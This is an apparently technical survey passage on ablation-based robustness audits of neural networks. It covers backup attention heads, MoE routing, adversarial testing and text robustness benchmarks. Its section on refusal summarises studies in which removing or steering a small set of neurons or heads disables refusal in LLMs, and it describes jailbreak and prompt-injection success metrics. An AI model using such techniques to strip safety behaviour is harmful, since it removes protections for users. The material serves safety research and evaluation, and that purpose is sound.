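Removing component $u$ changes the model's token scores by $\delta z_u$ when the model is intact and by $\delta z_{u|\mathcal{S}}$ when the group $\mathcal{S}$ is already missing, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. In the example, if A is the known component, removing B has no effect while A is present and a large effect once A is gone, so B gets a high score. The method needs two runs per candidate and two reference runs, or about 2,000 for a model with 1,024 heads. If the group has three members, the underlying change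 in $u$'s effect combines seven interactions, one for each member, each pair and the full group. The method gives only their combined effect, so interactions in opposite directions can cancel out.

The method was tested on GPT-2 small by removing the three name mover heads and ranking the remaining 141 heads. The ranking identified the eight documented backup heads with an AUC of 0.941. The best ranking based on the intact model alone scored 0.665, and ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, scored 0.758. When 16 other groups of three heads were removed instead, with similar damage to the model, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage the removal does.

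The AUC overstates how clean the ranked list is, because 133 of the 141 heads are not backups. Average precision, which falls when false candidates rank above true ones, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best intact-model method. Researchers also identified the documented backups by observing how heads change when the name movers are missing, which favours a method of this kind. But when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the chosen heads at their original outputs, the margin fell sharply, so the change in those heads was producing the repair. In eight other models, adding the heads they selected to an incomplete account of the task improved it more than adding random heads did, though this is a much easier test than recovering a known list.

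The score rises when a component's effect grows, so it would probably miss components that counteract a signal, such as the Mistral neuron, whose influence shrinks when the signal disappears. Accounting for all of the compensation would require looking for both increases and decreases in effect.

This method and the interaction contrast both compare a component's effect before and after something else fails. Gong and colleagues cause the failure by removing a chosen group, whereas in a robustness test the corruption causes it. Without testing any pairs, a crossed ablation can therefore find a backup that corruption has made essential, as it did for A. It can't find a backup that would matter only under some other kind of damage. To find one, the experimenter could remove each of, say, 20 critical heads in turn and score all the others, which takes about 20,000 combinations instead of 523,776.

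Vaidyanathan and colleagues offer another inexpensive check, based on activation patching in both directions. One run puts a component's corrupted value into the clean run, and the other puts its clean value into the corrupted run. With $Y$ as the model's output score, the interaction is

$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{clean, } k \text{ corrupted}} - Y_{\text{corrupted, } k \text{ clean}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

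Suppose a second kind of typo disables both A and B, and the model scores 30. Corrupting A alone leaves the score at 80, and restoring A alone brings it back to 80. The interaction is 80 − 80 − 80 + 30, or −50. The negative sign shows that A has a substitute, but not where it is. Testing all 1,024 heads this way would take about 2,050 runs, if the clean and corrupted texts have matching tokens.

In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers had negative interactions of this kind, which explains why corrupting those heads one at a time makes them look unimportant. A negative interaction alone does not identify a backup, since a main name mover also had one.

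Their results also suggest that interactions matter more under heavier corruption. They proved that the size of the interaction cannot exceed the product of three quantities: how far the corruption moves the component, how far it moves the parts of the model that bypass it, and how sharply the later layers curve. When the two texts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions of patching ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. When the names in the sentence were all different, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A developer who patches in only one direction could therefore get a reliable ranking for light corruption but a misleading one for heavy corruption.

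Ahmad and colleagues found that the weights alone partly predict which directions will respond. They measured how closely the vector the core writes matches the vectors each later direction reads. This match had rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 with the sizes of the slopes in the four models. Computing this match doesn't require running the model, so it could produce a shortlist for ablation. It does not predict whether a direction opposes the signal or passes it on, and it misses influence that works by changing where a head attends.

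### What expert routing adds

Mixture-of-experts models are designed in a way that allows compensation. The router picks the experts with the highest scores for each token, so if an experimenter makes one expert unavailable and lets the router choose again, the expert with the next-highest score takes its place. The measured loss is then the difference between the expert and its replacement, which can be small even if the expert's work is essential. Silencing the expert without replacing it instead measures the loss of its contribution. A study needs to report which method it used and how it weighted the remaining experts.

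Corruption can also change which experts run. Suppose the router selects an expert for 10% of clean questions and 30% of misspelt ones, and removing that expert lowers accuracy by 20 points on the questions that use it. The overall loss is 2 points on clean questions and 6 on misspelt ones, a contrast of +4, even though the expert is equally useful each time it runs. Reporting both how often the model uses each expert and the loss on those questions separates a change in routing from a change in the expert's value.

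An experimenter can test the routing by running the misspelt question with the expert choices from the clean run. If this restores the correct answer, the typo did at least part of its damage by sending tokens to the wrong experts. Running the clean question with the misspelt question's expert choices tests whether bad routing alone is enough to cause the error. Like activation patching, both tests need the tokens in the two versions to line up.

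OLMoE has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, so its 1,024 experts form 523,776 pairs, no fewer than for heads. The router's scores can narrow the search by showing which expert would replace a missing one within the same layer. They do not identify substitutes in other layers, because removing an expert changes the residual stream and may change every later routing decision.

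## Component tests with adversarially chosen inputs

An experimenter testing typos or scanning errors can run every version of the model on the same damaged inputs. This doesn't work for adversarial inputs, because an attacker searches for inputs that fool a particular model. Removing a component changes the model, so the ablated model may resist attacks made for the original while remaining just as vulnerable to new attacks made for it.

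### Why old attacks mislead

An attacker searches for adversarial inputs using one model's outputs or gradients. Testing an ablated model with attacks found on the intact model measures transfer, or how well attacks on one model work on another. Measuring the ablated model's adversarial robustness requires a new search on that model.

Reused attacks err in one direction. Let $\delta_i^*$ be the edit that does most harm to the intact model on question $i$, let $B$ be the set of allowed edits, and let $s_i^{-k}$ be the score without component $k$, as before. Then

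$$\min_{\delta \in B} s_i^{-k}(x_i+\delta) \;\le\; s_i^{-k}(x_i+\delta_i^*)$$

The left side is the ablated model's score under the edit that lowers its score most, and the right side is the ablated model's score under the edit that lowers the intact model's score most. Reusing attacks chosen for the intact model can therefore overstate the ablated model's robustness but cannot understate it.

In a hypothetical example, an experimenter removes component D from one copy of a model and a randomly chosen component from another. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

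| Model | Clean | Attacks found on the intact model | Attacks found on the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Without D | 78 | 60 | 22 |
| Without a random component | 79 | 45 | 21 |

With the old attacks, removing D seems to triple attacked accuracy, from 20% to 60%, and lowers accuracy on clean questions by only 2 points. The interaction contrast is (20 − 60) − (80 − 78), or −42, which makes D look like a damage-carrying component. A new search with D removed finds another route to wrong answers, which brings attacked accuracy back down to 22% and shrinks the contrast to −4.

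The last row shows how much of the apparent gain could come from any change to the model. A search often stops at the first edit that works, so the input only just crosses the model's decision boundary. Removing almost any component shifts that boundary slightly, and the model then handles some of these inputs correctly again. In the example, removing a random component produces 25 of the 40 points gained. The other 15 may mean that the old attacks relied on D, but that gain also disappears under the fresh search.

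Many ready-made adversarial test sets have the same problem, since their authors fitted the inputs to other models.

### Removing vulnerable filters from an image model

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, tried to find and remove the parts of an image classifier that attacks exploit. The classifier, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters, each responding to one pattern anywhere in the image. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter each image so that the classifier would assign it to a randomly chosen class.

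To rank the filters, they estimated each one's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to a score. The score was the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images. A filter's Shapley value was therefore its contribution to the attack minus its contribution to clean accuracy, so filters that contributed much to the attack and little to clean accuracy ranked high. Their sampling method concentrated on filters near the cut-off for the top 100. In a smaller network, it needed about a tenth as many samples as plain random sampling.

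They then held the 16 highest-ranked filters at their mean outputs. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 67%. An older ranking method needed 20 filters for the same reduction and left clean accuracy at 53.2%, so the Shapley ranking was better at finding filters that could be disabled to stop the attack with less loss of clean accuracy.

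The 0.1% success rate counts only attacks that made the network choose the attacker's class. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would choose that class just as often. A failed attack could still cause a wrong answer, although the researchers report that the modified network classified a large portion of the attacked images correctly.

The adversarial images were also made to fool the original network. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that a new attacker who knows which filters are missing can still fool the modified network, and they don't claim an effective defence against such an attacker. They give no success rate for this kind of attack, so the experiment shows which filters the old attacks used but not how much removing them improved robustness.

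They also tried attacks developed on other architectures, which succeeded 37% less often on average after the removal. This comparison is fairer because the attacks were fitted to neither version of the network, but it applies only to an attacker who cannot search for attacks on the network itself.

### How concentrated refusal is

Researchers have removed components from language models to study how the models refuse harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to make the model comply anyway. If refusal depends on a few components, an attacker may need to disrupt only those.

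Several studies found strong concentration in the MLP sublayers. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), removing 0.1% of MLP activations lowered the refusal rate in all eight models tested, by 36% to 98% of its original value. Large models were also vulnerable, with refusals falling from 86% to 18% in Llama 3.1 70B and from 78% to 8% in Qwen2.5 72B.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ended nearly all refusals in three smaller models by removing less than 1% of the MLP units. Most of these models had no safety training but already refused some harmful requests. Removing a random set of units of the same size had a much smaller effect, though it also lowered refusal in two of the models. The researchers drew only one random set.

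A random set is also a weak control because Yu and colleagues optimised their choice of units, partly so that the rest of the model would comply. Optimising an equally small set for an unrelated behaviour would show how much removing any carefully chosen set reduces refusal.

A model can also have more than one set of refusal units. When the researchers repeated the selection on the same version of a model, the overlap between sets (the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either) was only 0.26. At that overlap, two sets of equal size share about 41% of their units. A developer who protected one set could therefore leave another exposed.

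The results for attention heads vary more. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that removing a moderate number of selected heads made four models much more likely to give harmful answers. In Llama 3 8B, removing 50 of the 1,024 heads was enough to produce such answers. But in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), removing any single one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no effect on refusal. The two findings are compatible if heads can replace one another.

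*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studies attention heads that make refusal less likely in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It reports that removing 3% of these heads cut the rate of harmful outputs to below 10%. The heads resemble damage-carrying components, but showing that their removal protects against jailbreaks would require a new search for jailbreaks on the altered model.

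How concentrated a behavior is in a few components also depends on the model family. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) measured how much higher a model scores words that open a refusal than words that open a compliant answer. Removing 50 selected neurons lowered this difference by 61% in Qwen3-4B, by 39% in Llama 3.2 3B and not at all in Gemma 2 9B. Removing random neurons from the same layers of the Qwen model changed it by only 0.2%.

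For mixture-of-experts models, the evidence comes from steering vectors rather than from removing components. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) studied three such models in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. Steering only the experts had, on average, 54% of the effect of steering the whole layer at the same location. They concluded that refusal is spread unevenly across the architecture and that no single mechanism controls it.

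### What happens to the answers

A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean a model gives harmful help. Liu and colleagues removed the 50 neurons from Qwen3-4B and, on a small set of prompts, counted 12 of 14 refusals as having turned into compliance. On a set of 520 prompts, only three answers contained harmful content, and all three included disclaimers. In 57% of cases, the model replaced its standard refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. The neurons mostly controlled the wording of the refusal, and Liu and colleagues may have counted warnings as compliance in the smaller test.

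*Targeted Neuron Modulation* shows a similar gap between measures. Refusals fell by 44–79% in the Llama models, but their average score on a rubric for harmful compliance rose by only 6%, compared with 31% in the Qwen models.

Incoherent text can distort the count of refusals in either direction. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, removing whole attention layers from the small Qwen model seemed to eliminate refusal because a program that searched for refusal phrases found none, but the model was producing gibberish. Huang and colleagues saw the opposite in an older Qwen model. With 50 heads removed, none of its answers began by apologising for not understanding the request, but with 200 removed, 46% did. Counting those apologies as refusals would suggest that refusal had recovered, but the researchers attribute the change to uncertainty or incoherence. Experimenters therefore have to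 read a sample of the answers and check that the ablated model still handles harmless requests.

### Removing a component and manipulating it

Removing a component tests the model with only one replacement value for that component's output. An attacker can try to push the output to any value that some allowed input produces, including values that do more harm than removing the component.

Suppose three heads in a sentiment classifier each add 1 to the margin of the right label over the wrong one, giving a total margin of 3. Removing one head leaves a margin of 2, and the classifier is still right. If an attacker finds wording that makes one head contribute −4 instead of 1, the margin falls to −2 and the classifier is wrong. A neutral removal is a dose of 0 on the scale Ahmad and colleagues used for a signal's strength, but an attacker can look for inputs that produce a dose of −1 or lower.

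Srivastava and Panda (2026) report in *Attention Is Where You Attack* that removing certain heads barely changed refusals in three models. They also report that another manipulation, aimed at the layers containing those heads, made two of the models comply much more often. A removal test can therefore pass a component that an adversary could still exploit.

"Ablation" sometimes refers to changing a component's output rather than removing the component. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) uses the word for an intervention that pushes the outputs of selected heads away from refusal. In Llama 3 8B, pushing 21 selected heads raised harmful compliance from about zero to 99.5%, compared with 4.0% for the same number of random heads. In Llama 2 7B, the figures were 83.7% for 20 selected heads and 10.2% for random ones. These results show that changing the heads'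 outputs is enough to prevent refusal, but not what would happen if the heads were removed.

The two ways of choosing heads also select from different layers of the same models. Most of the heads that Yin and colleagues chose, because jailbreaks suppress them, are in the first four layers, while those that Huang and colleagues chose, because their outputs align with refusal, are mainly in the middle and upper layers.

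Liu and colleagues studied a harmless case, the language in which a model answers. They identified neurons in Qwen3-4B that respond to whether a prompt is in English or Chinese. Removing 200 of these neurons never made the model answer an English prompt in Chinese, but adding a vector to the residual stream did so for 99.1% of 580 prompts. Because the vector was added to the stream and not to those neurons, the comparison doesn't isolate one component. It does show that when removing neurons fails to change a behavior, another intervention may still change it. The same method worked in only three of the 19 models they tested.

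### Running a sound test

A sound adversarial test needs a separate search for attacks on the intact model, each ablated version and each random control. The experimenter can also try every attack on all the other versions, and count a question as failed for a version if any attack works on it. This makes the result more reliable because it partly corrects for a search that happened to go badly on one version.

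The searches on the intact and ablated models should also use the same limit on edits and the same number of candidates and restarts. Settings tuned on the intact model may work less well on the ablated one, so each version should receive the same amount of tuning. Ablation can also hinder a gradient-based search, because no gradient flows through a component fixed at a constant. The attack may then fail even though harmful inputs still exist.

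Ablation can slow an attack's search without making the model more robust, and plotting accuracy against the number of candidates helps to detect this. Suppose that after 100 candidates per question, attacked accuracy is 25% for the intact model and 40% for the ablated one, but after 1,000 it is 20% and 21%. Stopping at 100 would have suggested a 15-point gain in robustness, when the ablation had mainly slowed the search.

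Random controls need several draws here too. Yin and colleagues reported a 95% confidence interval of 10.2% plus or minus 11.6 points over ten runs with random heads in Llama 2 7B.

The interaction contrast requires refusal rates both on plain harmful requests and under attack, but most of the removal experiments described here used only plain requests. The contrast is also meaningless when a removal ends nearly all refusals, because an attack can't lower the refusal rate much further (a floor effect).

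With 500 questions and 500 candidates each, testing one version takes 250,000 answers. Testing the intact Qwen3-32B, its 128 single-sublayer ablations and 20 random controls would take about 37 million, compared with fewer than 2 million for the corruption audit. Reusing attacks can reduce this number because reused attacks can only overestimate an ablated model's accuracy. If they already lower it well below the intact model's, a new search can only widen the gap, provided that the search on the intact model was thorough. Apparent gains in accuracy always require a new search.

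Models retrained to resist attacks also need to be tested with inputs chosen specifically against them. Huang and colleagues randomly disabled heads during training to spread refusal over more of them, and report better resistance to several jailbreaks. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, started from the finding that removing a single direction from the residual stream disabled refusal in four models. They trained models to refuse without that direction, searched for the next direction on which refusal depended, and repeated the process. Six kinds of jailbreak then succeeded only 1.6% of the time on average. That low rate may partly reflect attacks transferring poorly from the original models, rather than robustness, if the attackers didn't search thoroughly on the retrained ones.

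## The state of robustness benchmarks

An audit of components needs pairs of clean and altered inputs with known answers. A robustness benchmark supplies altered inputs and fixed scoring rules, which saves experimenters from building their own test sets and makes their results easier to compare. But researchers designed most of these benchmarks to rank whole models, so many lack something an audit needs.

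### The image benchmarks that set the pattern

To make ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, since the benchmark tests how well a model handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

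Some corruptions are harder than others for every model. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of the older AlexNet. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

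Suppose a model's error rates at the five severities of fog are 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and AlexNet's are 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The model's corruption error for fog is 165/300, or 55%. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50's was 76.7%, and AlexNet's is 100% by definition.

A model can lower this score just by becoming more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also defined a relative corruption error, which subtracts each model's clean error at every severity:

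$$\text{Relative } CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s} \big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

This second score is closely related to the interaction contrast. When an experimenter removes component $k$, the numerator grows by the contrasts at the five severities added together, while the denominator stays the same:

$$\text{Relative } CE^{-k}_c - \text{Relative } CE_c = \frac{\sum_s I_{s,c}(k)}{\sum_{s} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

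An experimenter can calculate the contrast from the relative errors of an intact and an ablated model, but needs the separate error rates to interpret it.

The published results include one pair of models that differ mainly in one component, batch normalisation. VGG-19, a convolutional network, had a clean error of 27.6% without it and 25.8% with it, while mean corruption error fell from 88.9% to 81.6%. In relative terms, clean error fell by 7% and corruption error by 8%, so most of the improvement could reflect better general accuracy. The improvement varied between corruptions. Corruption error fell from 102% to 85% for pixelation, but only from 97% to 94% for elastic distortion.

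*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set a similar standard for attacks. Researchers had often tested new defences with weak attacks, and later attacks broke many of those defences. RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, on every model. Each attack is run only on the images where the earlier ones failed. On small images, the attacks may change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. The leading model in 2021 correctly classified 92.2% of clean images and 66.6% under attack.

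A model's score under attack is an upper limit on its robustness, since a better attack could lower the score. RobustBench therefore flags results where AutoAttack may have overestimated robustness, and accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model. Component audits could do the same, because an ablated model may also need an attack designed for it.

Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks are unreliable against them. Language models fit these rules poorly because their inputs are discrete tokens, which an attacker cannot change by a tiny amount, and because they often sample their output tokens at random.

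*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard attack is unrealistically strong. Even simple detectors found nearly all of the images it altered, so the attack would rarely succeed in practice. But an attacker who knew about a detector could look for changes that evade it, and the detection rates for the standard attack do not show how often that would work.

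### Corruptions that occur together

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, but real conditions often produce several at once. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of photography in dim light. A wide aperture leaves part of the scene out of focus, a long exposure blurs moving objects, and a high sensitivity setting adds noise. A photographer who shortens the exposure to reduce blur may have to accept more noise.

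Their solution is to describe the conditions with a causal model, a diagram showing which factors influence which others. They then estimate how much accuracy $M$ would change if someone set one factor $V$ to a different value and let the others respond:

$$\text{ACE} = \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V=1)] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V=0)]$$

"Do" means the experimenter sets the value instead of selecting images that happen to have it. Drenkow and colleagues simulated ten sets of conditions, each with five corruptions and random links between their severities. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one corruption goes from absent to mild. Swin-B is a transformer.

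| Corruption | ResNet-50 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise, alone | −29.1 | −10.8 |
| Impulse noise, first set of conditions | −7.0 | −4.9 |
| Impulse noise, second set | −12.4 | −9.9 |
| Pixelation, alone | −12.8 | −9.4 |
| Pixelation, first set of conditions | −5.3 | −9.1 |
| Pixelation, second set | −3.9 | −8.3 |

Pixelation harms ResNet-50 more than Swin-B when it occurs alone, but harms Swin-B more when it occurs with other corruptions. A benchmark that tests corruptions only in isolation would therefore misrank the two models' sensitivity to pixelation on images with several corruptions. Part of the reversal may be a floor effect, since the other corruptions may already have made ResNet-50 fail on images where pixelation would otherwise have caused the failure.

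The method can also estimate these effects from images that contain a mixture of corruptions, without setting any factor. The estimates were within one point of the true effects on average, and leaving out up to four links from the causal model added less than half a point of error. But Drenkow and colleagues simulated the conditions, because public image collections rarely record the camera settings the method needs, and they did not test it on text.

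The same objection applies to text. A faint scan can produce misread characters, missing spaces and broken lines together. A component that protects against misread characters may depend on intact spaces, and an audit that applies one corruption at a time would miss this dependence. Adding a few combinations of mild corruptions would test for it without requiring a full causal model.

### What the text benchmarks change

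Early text benchmarks concentrated on attacks. In 2021, AdvGLUE applied automated attacks to items from GLUE, a set of standard language tests. PromptRobust later altered the instructions that models receive. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (Jamshidi, Khomh et al., 2026) reports that even minor changes to those instructions could lower performance substantially.

Newer suites cover a wider range of changes. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tests 17 kinds of change, including spelling, capital letters, passive sentences, negation, casual style and Singaporean English. It applies them to up to six tasks, with about 100 altered items for each kind of change in each task. The eight models tested range from BERT and GPT-2 to GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

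*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tests 12 open models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. It inserts typos, doubles letters or removes letters in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions. It also edits the answer options, for example by replacing one with "None of these", and varies the instructions in a writing task.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, divided prompts into five parts: the model's role, the directive (the task itself), additional information, the output format and examples. They changed one part at a time by adding special characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, rewriting sentences or deleting the whole part. Because these components are parts of the prompt, the study did not test which parts of a model are fragile. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and three open models with 12 to 70 billion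 parameters.

Jamshidi and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 in conversations that started from ethical questions. They had a language model rewrite the questions to add pressures such as a deadline, a deception or a conflict of interest. Each further round added another pressure to the conversation so far.

### Whether the answer key is still right

An answer marked wrong on an altered question counts as a robustness failure only if the answer key is still correct for that question. Benchmarks differ greatly in how carefully they check this.

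Otmakhova and colleagues checked their test items most thoroughly. GPT-4o wrote the changes, and a program discarded any that altered more letters than expected. For the four classification tasks, four paid annotators then judged whether each text was fluent and contained the intended change. Most tests kept 70% to 90% of their items at this stage. In a second round, annotators chose the correct answer without seeing the original one. The researchers updated the answer key if the answer had changed and removed the item if annotators were unsure. For the maths and instruction-following tasks, the researchers checked the answers themselves.

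Kodavali and Singh instead compared how often words occur in the original and the altered questions. They found no significant difference (p = 0.975) and concluded that the changes preserved meaning. But this test compares the vocabulary of the whole collection, so it cannot detect whether a single question changed meaning. Removing one letter can turn "eighty" into "eight", which changes the answer to a maths problem but has almost no effect on overall word counts. Kodavali and Singh also acknowledge that questions often became unreadable when half the words were altered, so a fall in accuracy at that level partly measures how much information the typos destroyed.

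In the study by Zheng and colleagues, human reviewers checked how the prompts were divided into parts. To select the final attacks, the researchers ranked the altered prompts by how much perplexity had risen and kept the top 20%. They say this filter keeps the prompts linguistically plausible, but they also interpret a larger rise as a greater disturbance of meaning. The filter therefore favours the prompts that are least likely to preserve the task. Deleting the directive is an extreme case, because the model may no longer be able to tell what it should do. Llama 3.3 70B failed on 100% of the biomedical questions after this deletion, but that is hardly evidence that it lacks robustness.

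Jamshidi and colleagues used keywords such as "urgent" to confirm that a rewritten question contained the intended pressure, and read a small sample to check that the task was the same. It is difficult to check this for ethical questions, because adding a conflict of interest may change the best advice, and a model that changes its answer may be right to do so.

### What the scores count

The FLUKE score is easy to mistake for lost accuracy. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the model answers original item $i$ correctly and 0 if not, and let $m_i$ be the same for the altered item. The score, which Otmakhova and colleagues call unrobustness, is

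$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

$U$ counts gains as well as losses. If an alteration to 100 test items spoils 10 correct answers and corrects 4 wrong ones, $U$ is 14 but accuracy falls by only 6 points. The researchers count gains because a model that succeeds only after a change of wording still depends on the wording. Gains can be common. When the researchers replaced names with ones from underrepresented regions, $U$ averaged 25.8 for finding names in text, and in most cases the names became easier to find.

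An audit needs separate counts of losses and gains. Removing a component might change 10 losses and 4 gains to 4 losses and 10 gains. The interaction contrast would change, but $U$ would stay at 14. Random variation in the output can also raise $U$, and running each original question twice would show by how much.

Zheng and colleagues report an attack success rate, the share of altered prompts that lead to a wrong answer. They do not appear to exclude questions that the model gets wrong even without an attack. The table shows their results for GPT-4o on biomedical questions after they inserted special characters. In the control, they altered no meaningful part of the prompt.

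| Part altered | Success rate, all altered prompts | Success rate, after the perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Additional information | 46.0% | 55.0% |
| Role | 46.0% | 47.0% |
| Examples | 45.5% | 47.5% |
| Output format | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| None (control) | 44.0% | 55.0% |

The control "succeeded" 44% of the time, so damaging the directive added only 12 points, and damaging the role added 2. After filtering, the difference between the directive and the control fell to 5 points, and three of the other parts had lower rates than the control. The directive seems to be the most sensitive part, especially when the change is severe, but a success rate of 56% or 60%, given without the control, greatly overstates the effect of the special characters.

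The comparison with PromptRobust has a related problem, because the two methods were probably not measured under the same conditions. On code generation, the new method's mean success rate across the five models was 59.8%, against 31.2% for PromptRobust. But an attack should not do less damage than a control, and for GPT-4o the control with special characters scored 45.0% before filtering, well above PromptRobust's best result of 29.1% on the same task.

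Jamshidi and colleagues combine several signals into a robustness index, $\max(0, 1 - \text{MDS} + \text{RP})$. MDS measures harmful content, and RP is the fraction of phrases from a list of typical refusals that appear in the answer. The index therefore rewards a model for using many refusal phrases, although one clear sentence is enough to refuse. In their worked example, MDS is 0.09 and RP is 0.32, which gives an index of 1.23, but they print 0.91. They rank Llama 3 8B as the most stable model under growing pressure, followed by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3. Their main tables contain symbols instead of numbers, so readers cannot check how large the differences are.

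### How much recent models lose

GPT-5 is the newest closed model in these four studies. The table shows its $U$ on four tasks, where lower is better.

| Change to the text | Maths | Instructions | Finding names | Resolving pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 1.0 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Active to passive | 1.0 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Casual style | 4.0 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 14.0 |
| Negation | 7.0 | 23.0 | 10.5 | 22.4 |
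| Average over all tests | 1.6 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 7.7 |

GPT-5 has nearly saturated the maths spelling test, and its result changed on about one problem in a hundred. The test still distinguishes between smaller models, since $U$ was 10 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2 for the 70B version. Instruction following remains harder, perhaps because small changes in wording can alter an instruction's meaning.

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that changes that keep the text fluent, such as negation, do more damage than typos. The comparison is uneven because negation often changes the correct answer, and the model then has to respond to the change instead of ignoring it. Casual style is a fairer comparison with spelling. It caused more changes in GPT-5's results than spelling did on all four tasks, though the difference was only 0.1 points in finding names. Warning GPT-5 about the type of alteration did not consistently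 improve its results.

Neither size nor training in step-by-step reasoning guarantees robustness. On maths problems, average $U$ fell from 10.8 in Llama 3.1 8B to 4.2 in the 70B model, but rose to 5.5 in the 405B model. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did well on maths (2.0) but had the worst average of the eight models at finding names (13.0).

Typos lowered Phi-3.5-mini's MMLU score by 10.6%, the largest loss on that test among the smaller models that Kodavali and Singh tested. Phi-4, which has about four times as many parameters, lost 9.8% on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. On GPQA, a very hard science test, Llama 3.1 8B did better with half the words altered than with none. Small models may be close to guessing on GPQA, so this gain could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the MMLU tests three times, the standard deviations were between 0.5 and 1.0, so differences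 of a point or less mean little.

Editing the answer options often lowered accuracy more than damaging the words did. Replacing the correct option with "None of these" caused the largest losses on most tests. This edit leaves a valid answer but requires the model to reject every other option. Replacing a wrong option with the same phrase slightly improved accuracy on three of the four tests.

None of the four studies tested a closed model released in 2026, so their results do not show how much typos or paraphrases lower the performance of current closed models. Hu and colleagues found a failure rate of about 7% when they gave Gemma 4 31B rewritten questions, which is the best figure for a recent open model. In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) found no single benchmark that covers noise, attacks and other real-world conditions, which also makes it hard to combine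 results from different suites.

### Success rates for harmful requests

Other benchmarks test whether attackers can make models break their rules. HarmBench automates the search for prompts that produce harmful answers, and JailbreakBench provides standard attacks and scoring. These attacks succeed if the model gives the harmful help requested. Prompt injection is a related threat in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document that the model processes for someone else. It succeeds if the model carries out the instruction.

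The success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, and two models with the same single-attempt rate can differ widely after many attempts. Suppose two models each comply with 2% of single attempts. In the first model, every request has a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt. In the second, half the requests have a 4% chance and the other half never succeed. After 100 attempts per request, the attacker succeeds on $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%, of requests in the first model and only 49% in the second.

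The grader, which is usually a program or another language model, matters just as much when success is rare. If $r$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of successes that the grader recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

$$\text{reported rate} = tr + f(1-r)$$

Suppose a model gives harmful help in 2% of its answers ($r$), and the automated grader flags 90% of harmful answers ($t$) and 10% of harmless ones ($f$). The reported rate is then 11.6%, and most of the reported successes are false alarms. If an ablation changes the model's style and $f$ falls to 5%, the reported rate drops to 6.7%, although the model gives harmful help just as often. An experimenter could easily conclude, wrongly, that the ablated component contributed to the harmful answers. People should therefore grade a sample of answers from both the intact and the ablated model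 without knowing which is which.

Two developers' published attack success rates are comparable only if both developers state the number of attempts, the attacker's knowledge of the model and the grading method. Jamshidi and colleagues add that most robustness benchmarks test single prompts, whereas a real attacker can keep trying over a long conversation.

### Using benchmarks for component audits

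The table compares the four newer suites on features that matter for an audit.

| Suite | Clean and altered pairs | Levels of severity | Open models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otmakhova and colleagues | Yes | None | 5 of 8 |
| Kodavali and Singh | Yes | 10%, 30%, 50% of words | 12 of 12 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes | None | 3 of 5 |
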